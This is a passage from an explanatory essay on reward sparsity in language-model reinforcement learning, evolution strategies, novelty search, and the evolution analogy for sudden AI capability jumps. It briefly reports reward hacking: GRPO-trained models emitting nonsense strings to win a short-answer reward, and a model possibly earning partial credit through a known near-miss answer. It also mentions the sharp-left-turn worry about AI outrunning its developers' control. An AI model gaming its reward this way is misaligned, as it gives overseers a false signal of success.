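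In one experiment, the model had to write a particular film quotation. The dense reward depended on how many single-character edits separated its output from the quotation. In another, a model had to solve one AIME problem, and a second language model gave partial credit for five milestones in the solution. The table shows how often each model succeeded before and after training.

| Model and task | Before | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
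|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights, quotation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Partial credit helped when the base model already succeeded occasionally. But these results don't refute Yue's. A model that solves a problem on 3.9 percent of attempts has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128, so pass@k would have counted the AIME problem as one the base model could already solve. Even at the 0.5 percent rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 99 percent. The 8-billion-weight model is the only base model in the table that tests the claim, because it never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and it learned nothing from either reward.

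The team also trained a version of the 7-billion-weight model to avoid the right answer to the AIME problem. When they then trained this version with partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never got the answer right. A model earns 0.6 for reaching all five milestones, and also for answering 118, a known near miss for the correct 117, so this one may have learned only to earn partial credit. The researchers designed the reward for a single problem whose solution they knew, which made it unusually informative, and they tested the model on that same problem.

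A process reward needs information about which steps are right. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods, two of which estimated the value of a partial answer by letting the model finish it several times and counting the successes. On a graph-search task that the base model never solved, every count was zero, so these two methods had no more to learn from than the two that scored only complete answers. None of the four ever solved the task, even though the researchers trained the methods that scored intermediate steps about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on a version that the base model solved about 20 percent of the time. An accurate judge of intermediate steps could have supplied information that the model's own attempts lacked.

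### Supplying the missing steps

Engineers try to get some successes early, for example by mixing easy and hard tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on problems that need different numbers of steps. While the model almost never solves the long problems, the few rewards it gets on them come mostly from lucky guesses, which teach it little. Training on the short problems keeps improving features that the long ones also need, even after the model has mastered the short ones. If each level is much harder than the one before, the theory predicts a long period with almost no reward at the next level, followed by a rapid rise. Smaller jumps in difficulty should therefore help, as two-part problems helped models with three-part ones.

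Partial credit works best as a temporary aid. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the model needed it to start learning the programming tasks, but mastered them only after the researchers returned to rewarding only complete success. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, a model that had already learned the quotation did worse with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because close approximations received nearly as much reward as the exact text.

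Demonstrations put a success directly into a group. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model sees its own failed attempts with written criticism of them, then writes improved answers. If the original group contained no success but an improved answer is right, that answer replaces one of the failures. In a group of eight, it has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has one of −1/8, so the model can learn from the group again. The model learns to give the improved answer without seeing the criticism. Huang's team reports that their method needed about 2.2 times fewer training steps than a comparison method to reach the same performance, but they measured this on chat and writing tasks scored by other language models, not on problems the base model always failed.

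Changing the prompt can also produce a first success. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. When the instruction was "close the microwave", the arm picked up a nearby mug and stalled, probably because the model had learned a similar task that involved putting a mug in a microwave. None of the observed attempts succeeded. A second model processed recordings of the failures and proposed new instructions. With "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the arm closed the door on some attempts, without any change to the model's weights.

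Throughout, the reward depended only on whether the door ended up closed. Jiang and colleagues then trained the model on these attempts, raising the probability of the successful movements under both the new instruction and the original one. As the model got better at following the original instruction, they used that instruction more often. The success rate in training became nearly perfect, while under ordinary training with random variation in the arm's movements it rose later and levelled off lower. The model could therefore already push a door, even though its success rate with the original wording had been zero. Similarly, adding noise to a language model's output had revealed Countdown solutions that it rarely gave by default.

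## What changes when weights are searched by mutation and selection?

Reinforcement learning usually samples different answers from one set of weights, while evolution strategies try out noisy copies of the weights. A noisy copy can land on the far side of a barrier that a small gradient step cannot cross. Whether this helps the search past the barrier depends on how large the noise is relative to the barrier.

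### Climbing a smoothed score

Let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ, where higher is better. Evolution strategies climb the average score of the noisy copies:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here ε is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, σ is the size of the noise, and E means the average over the noise. J is a smoothed version of F because each value of J is an average of F over a neighbourhood.

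The slope of J is easiest to find for a single weight. The copies x lie around θ in a bell curve p(x) of width σ, and J adds up F(x)p(x) over all x. Moving θ shifts the bell curve but leaves F alone. The height of the curve at x changes at the rate p(x)(x − θ)/σ², so the slope of J is the average of F(x)(x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ = σε, this becomes

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The same formula holds for any number of weights, as Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. It never uses the slope of F, so F can have jumps. With N copies, the update is

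θ ← θ + (α/(Nσ)) Σ Rᵢεᵢ

where Rᵢ is the score of copy i and α is the step size. Most versions first subtract the average score, so that copies with below-average scores push the weights away from their noise.

Suppose the score rises with a slope of 1, except for a Gaussian dip of depth 1 and width 0.1 centred at x = 1:

F(x) = x − exp(−(x − 1)²/(2 × 0.1²))

At its steepest, the dip contributes a downward slope of about 6.1, far more than the ordinary upward slope of 1. A gradient climber that starts at 0 and takes small steps stops near 0.75, where the score is 0.71. It would have to let its score fall to about zero to get past the dip.

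Averaging over noise of size 0.3 widens the dip to √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Its area stays the same, so its depth also falls to about 0.32. The dip's steepest downward slope is then about 0.6, which is less than 1, so the smoothed score rises all the way. Any noise above about 0.23 would do the same.

A single pair of copies can still suggest the wrong direction. When θ is 0.75, a copy 0.3 to the right lands in the dip and scores 0.17, while one 0.3 to the left scores 0.45. At a distance of 0.6, the right copy scores 1.35 and the left scores 0.15, which correctly favors moving right. Averaged over all the noise, the slope is about +0.42. The search crosses the dip because J, the average score of the copies, rises steadily from 0.52 to 0.68 as θ moves from 0.75 to 1, even though F, the score of the network without noise, falls from 0.71 to zero.

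Smoothing removes only barriers that are narrow compared with the noise. If the dip were ten times as deep and ten times as wide, noise of 0.3 would reduce its adverse slope only from 6.1 to 5.6. Smoothing flattens narrow peaks as much as narrow dips, so the search may miss a good solution that works only within a narrow range of settings.

### What the noise costs

The more weights a network has, the less information each mutated copy gives about any one of them. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the resulting error in the estimated gradient when the score is nearly linear over the range of the noise. With D weights and N random directions, each tried forwards and backwards, the average squared error is (D + 1)/N times the gradient's squared length. For a billion weights and 30 directions, the typical error is about 5,800 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the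 error to the gradient's length would take about a billion directions.

An update can still make progress if most of its error lies in directions that don't affect the score. Suppose the score curves downwards equally along k directions, which include the gradient, and is flat along all the others. With the best step size, the formula implies that a search needs about 1 + (k + 1)/N times as many steps as one that uses the exact gradient, so the slowdown depends on the number of curved directions rather than the total number of weights. With N = 30 and k = 300, the search needs about 11 times as many steps. If the score curved along all billion directions, it would need about 33 million times as many.

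The noise also has to stay small. Noise of 0.3 was harmless with one weight, but with a million weights it would put each copy about 300 units from θ. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if the noise shrinks faster than 1/√D as networks grow, the update approaches the ordinary gradient for a broad class of scores. With larger noise, the update can diverge. Noise this small keeps the search stable but removes most of its ability to detect better scores beyond a barrier.

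### When selection follows the gradient

Even a method that only keeps or rejects mutations can behave like gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) study a single network, adding Gaussian noise of size σ to every weight at each step. They keep the change if the loss U does not rise, and keep it with probability exp(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU. A larger β makes selection stricter.

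One weight on a slope g shows why this works. Let a mutation move the weight by s, either up or down with equal chance. The downhill move always survives. The uphill move raises the loss by about gs, so it survives with probability of about 1 − βgs. The average movement is then

½(−s) + ½s(1 − βgs) = −½βgs²

Most of the movement cancels out, and the rest is proportional to the slope. Whitelam and colleagues derive the same result for many weights, which follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If selection rejects every harmful mutation, the weights still drift down the gradient, but their speed doesn't depend on its steepness.

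The match is exact only as the mutations shrink to zero, although Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations with mutations of ordinary size. Averaging over many runs from the same start removes the noise, but the average resembles a single gradient descent path only while the runs stay close together. If half the runs end up on each side of a hill in the loss, their average position may be on top of it.

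*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) proves a related result for searches that try many mutants and keep the best one. As the number of mutants grows without limit, the winning mutation approaches the gradient step. The proof requires tiny steps, a locally smooth score and a nonzero gradient. It does not cover evolution strategies, which combine many mutants into one update.

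Testing that many mutants is seldom practical. With three weights, one random direction in four lies within 60 degrees of the gradient, but with 100 weights only about one in 20 million does, according to the formula from Kucharavy and colleagues.

The two kinds of search behave differently when these conditions fail. Large mutations can jump over a narrow barrier, and a population can keep several solutions at once, as in tunnelling. Whitelam and colleagues exclude such schemes from their result, along with those that change the network's structure. Mutations can also find improvements on a score made of flat steps, where there is no slope to follow.

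### When progress points the wrong way

Some scores, which researchers call deceptive, mislead a search over long distances. For example, a robot in a maze might score higher the closer it ends up to the exit. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, a search that follows the score will lead the robot into the dead end, while the correct route may begin by moving away from the exit. Modest smoothing with noise doesn't help, because the misleading slope extends much farther than the noise does.

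*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested an alternative called novelty search. The experiment evolved small networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze, using a method that could add neurons and connections as well as change weights. One version selected networks whose robots finished close to the exit. Novelty search instead selected networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished, regardless of their distance from the exit. It scored each network by the average distance from its robot's finishing point to the nearest earlier finishing points.

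In a maze with deceptive dead ends, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting for closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40. Both methods always succeeded in an easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 when selecting for closeness.

Rewarding difference works here because the first robot to finish in a dead end gets a high novelty score, but the hundredth gets almost none. To finish somewhere new, later robots have to get round more walls, so selection favours better steering even though steering isn't rewarded directly. In Avida, the researchers had to choose which simpler functions to reward. Novelty search doesn't need a list of useful intermediate stages, but it does need a description of behaviour that distinguishes those stages from one another.

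Novelty search fails when there are too many ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, robots could wander off into empty space, where every spot was new but useless for solving the maze, and novelty search seldom found the exit. The description of behaviour matters for the same reason. If it records only the finishing point on a grid of ten by ten squares, there are only 100 possible outcomes. If it records 20 features with ten values each, there are 10²⁰, and a search could go on finding new behaviour indefinitely without coming near the goal.

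### Thirty copies of a language model

Researchers long assumed that billions of weights were far too many for evolution strategies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of language models with only 30 noisy copies per update. Earlier work on networks with at most a few million weights had, by their account, used 10,000 copies or more. (Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in the best-known of those studies at 1,440.)

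The main test was the number puzzle Countdown. Each copy always wrote its most probable next token, so differences between copies came only from the weights. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. The table shows the percent accuracy of some of the models. The GRPO results are for groups of 30 answers.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
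| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same training settings for evolution strategies throughout, but tuned the settings of the reinforcement learning methods for each model. In a second test, they rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to write short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did, even without the penalty. The team's explanation is that when a cheat works only at precise weights, nearby weights score poorly, so its average score is low, like that of the narrow peak in the smoothing example.

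A noisy copy of a large model takes up as much memory as the model, so large populations need a lot of memory. Sarkar and colleagues reduce this need with a method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, often just a column and a row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a column and a row need only 8,192 random numbers. The team reports a hundredfold increase in training speed for billion-weight models trained with large populations.

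They used this speed to train a language model from scratch using only whole-number calculations, with populations of up to 1,048,576. Its test loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional transformer trained by backpropagation. The two models had different designs, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training method. Both are weak language models; guessing every byte with equal probability would give a loss of 8 bits. They found that training from scratch needed large populations, whereas 30 copies were enough for fine-tuning.

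EGGROLL's restricted noise changes what the search climbs. Kaya and Hashemi show that the average update is still the exact gradient when the score is quadratic, but they also construct a score for which it pushes the weights away from a true peak. The noise in that example is large enough for the curvature to change a good deal within its range, so the example shows that the problem is possible but not that it occurs in language models. Using fewer random numbers adds only about 0.1 percent to the squared error at a width of 4,096. Kaya and Hashemi also halved the number of evaluations per direction, and their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons at equal running time, with models of up to 14 billion weights.

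A score can also combine several separate answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The model earned 2 points for a right answer it claimed to know, none for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and 1 point whenever it said it didn't know. Training with evolution strategies made these claims much better at distinguishing right from wrong answers in every model tested. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, a standard measure of this sensitivity rose from 0.29 to 1.02, where zero is chance. Park and colleagues argue that backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across separate conversations, but a policy gradient wouldn't need one, because it could reward both answers with the joint score. The study shares authors with that of Qiu and colleagues,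 so it isn't independent support.

### Does the lead hold up?

In later comparisons, evolution strategies had a smaller lead over GRPO, or none. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the two methods on four tasks, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The model's accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5 percent to 74.5 percent with GRPO, 75.1 percent with 100 updates of evolution strategies, and 78.6 percent with 300. On chemistry questions, GRPO did better than the shorter evolutionary run and slightly worse than the longer one. The large gaps that Qiu and colleagues reported may therefore depend on the models or on how well GRPO was set up.

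Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies using equal computation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. GRPO raised average accuracy more when the models had one attempt per problem, but evolution strategies did better with 16 or 32 attempts. After training on GSM8K, the GRPO models solved fewer problems than their base models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, which is the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. Ba and colleagues suggest that a varied population helps preserve different ways of solving a problem, though their proof covers only cases where the updated model inherits the population's advantage.

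The sharpest criticism of evolution strategies is that they cause forgetting. Hoy and colleagues cite a study by Abdi and colleagues in which small models forgot much more after evolution strategies than after GRPO. In Hoy and colleagues' own experiments, training on four tasks in a row lowered the score on MMLU, the broad exam test, from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies but raised it to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Training for 300 updates per task also hurt performance on tasks learned earlier, while training for 100 mostly did not. Ba and colleagues found little forgetting with suitable settings and attribute the earlier reports to overfitting to small training sets. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 training problems per task, so their result doesn't rule out this explanation.

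### Barrier crossing or an easy neighbourhood?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies succeed because the noise smooths a jagged score, though they say this still needs direct evidence. If they are right, the search might be crossing barriers that stop gradient methods. Most later measurements suggest instead that the region around the starting weights is easy to search.

Hoy and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from the original model to the one found by evolution strategies, and accuracy improved gradually along the way. They also tested three evenly spaced mixtures of the evolutionary and GRPO solutions, and accuracy didn't collapse at any of them. A barrier could still lie between the points they tested, or show up only in a finer measure than accuracy, but there is no evidence that either search had to cross one.

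The two solutions are nevertheless far apart. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 87 times as far as GRPO had. Almost all of this was random drift. If the score ignored the weights completely, T updates would move them an expected squared distance of

α²TD/N

where α now includes the division by σ. With Hoy's settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, D of about 4 billion and N = 30), the distance comes to about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. The useful part of the change was tiny by comparison. This is what the earlier calculation would lead us to expect if few directions matter and most are nearly flat, and it explains how 30 copies can be enough. Qiu and colleagues likewise point to low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason. Ba and colleagues report that larger models need smaller populations, which also fits, because good changes seem to be denser around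 larger models.

GRPO barely improved the smallest Qwen2.5 model, while evolution strategies raised it to 14.4 percent. This gap doesn't show barrier crossing, though it looks like the best case for it, because GRPO stalls when a group contains no successes, which is a plateau rather than a barrier. The unchanged model had also reached 12.8 percent with output noise and a vote in the experiments of Dufour and colleagues, so the ability was already within reach of the original weights. The practical gain from evolution strategies was a single model that did about as well with one answer.

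Better evidence for barrier crossing would need a case where gradient descent on the same score stops at a local optimum, a search with larger noise gets past it, and researchers can find no path between the two solutions that avoids a drop in score. Varying only the noise would help, because the one-weight example predicts that the search gets stuck when the noise is below a threshold.

### Natural selection as an analogy for training

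People who worry about sudden jumps in AI often point to human evolution. Natural selection changed our ancestors slowly, and then human abilities grew rapidly within a short time. They argue that many small training steps could likewise produce an AI whose abilities suddenly exceed its developers' control, which some writers call a sharp left turn.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope disputes the comparison and attributes the human take-off to culture. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection adjusts the genes once per generation. For most animals, death erases everything the brain has learned. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. In Pope's view, the jump came from passing more learning between generations,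 so it is little evidence of what a small change to a brain can do. AI developers don't run billions of training steps and then delete what was learned after a single outer step, so Pope sees no similar gain available to an AI from keeping learning that was previously lost.

One reply is that AI models also start from scratch, and that better ways of passing on what they have learned could speed up progress. Pope answers that each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each used three times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only half as much as the newest. But he accepts that AI systems could speed up progress by doing AI research or by seeking out their own training data.

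Pope's argument removes one example of a jump, but it can't establish that small steps lead to smooth progress. He says that larger or more efficient brains improve individual abilities continuously. But networks learning parities also change continuously, and their accuracy still jumps. How smoothly a capability appears depends on the task and how it is scored, as well as on the size of the steps.

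Others compare training to selective breeding. Breeders choose their animals' living conditions and which traits to select, much as developers choose the data and the rewards. Unlike natural selection, breeding can be planned ahead, which matters for the question of small steps. A breeder can keep a line of animals that is worse for now because a later cross will need it, and a developer can reward an intermediate skill or change the score halfway through training. Breeders still have to wait for useful variation to arise by chance, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction for every weight at each update.
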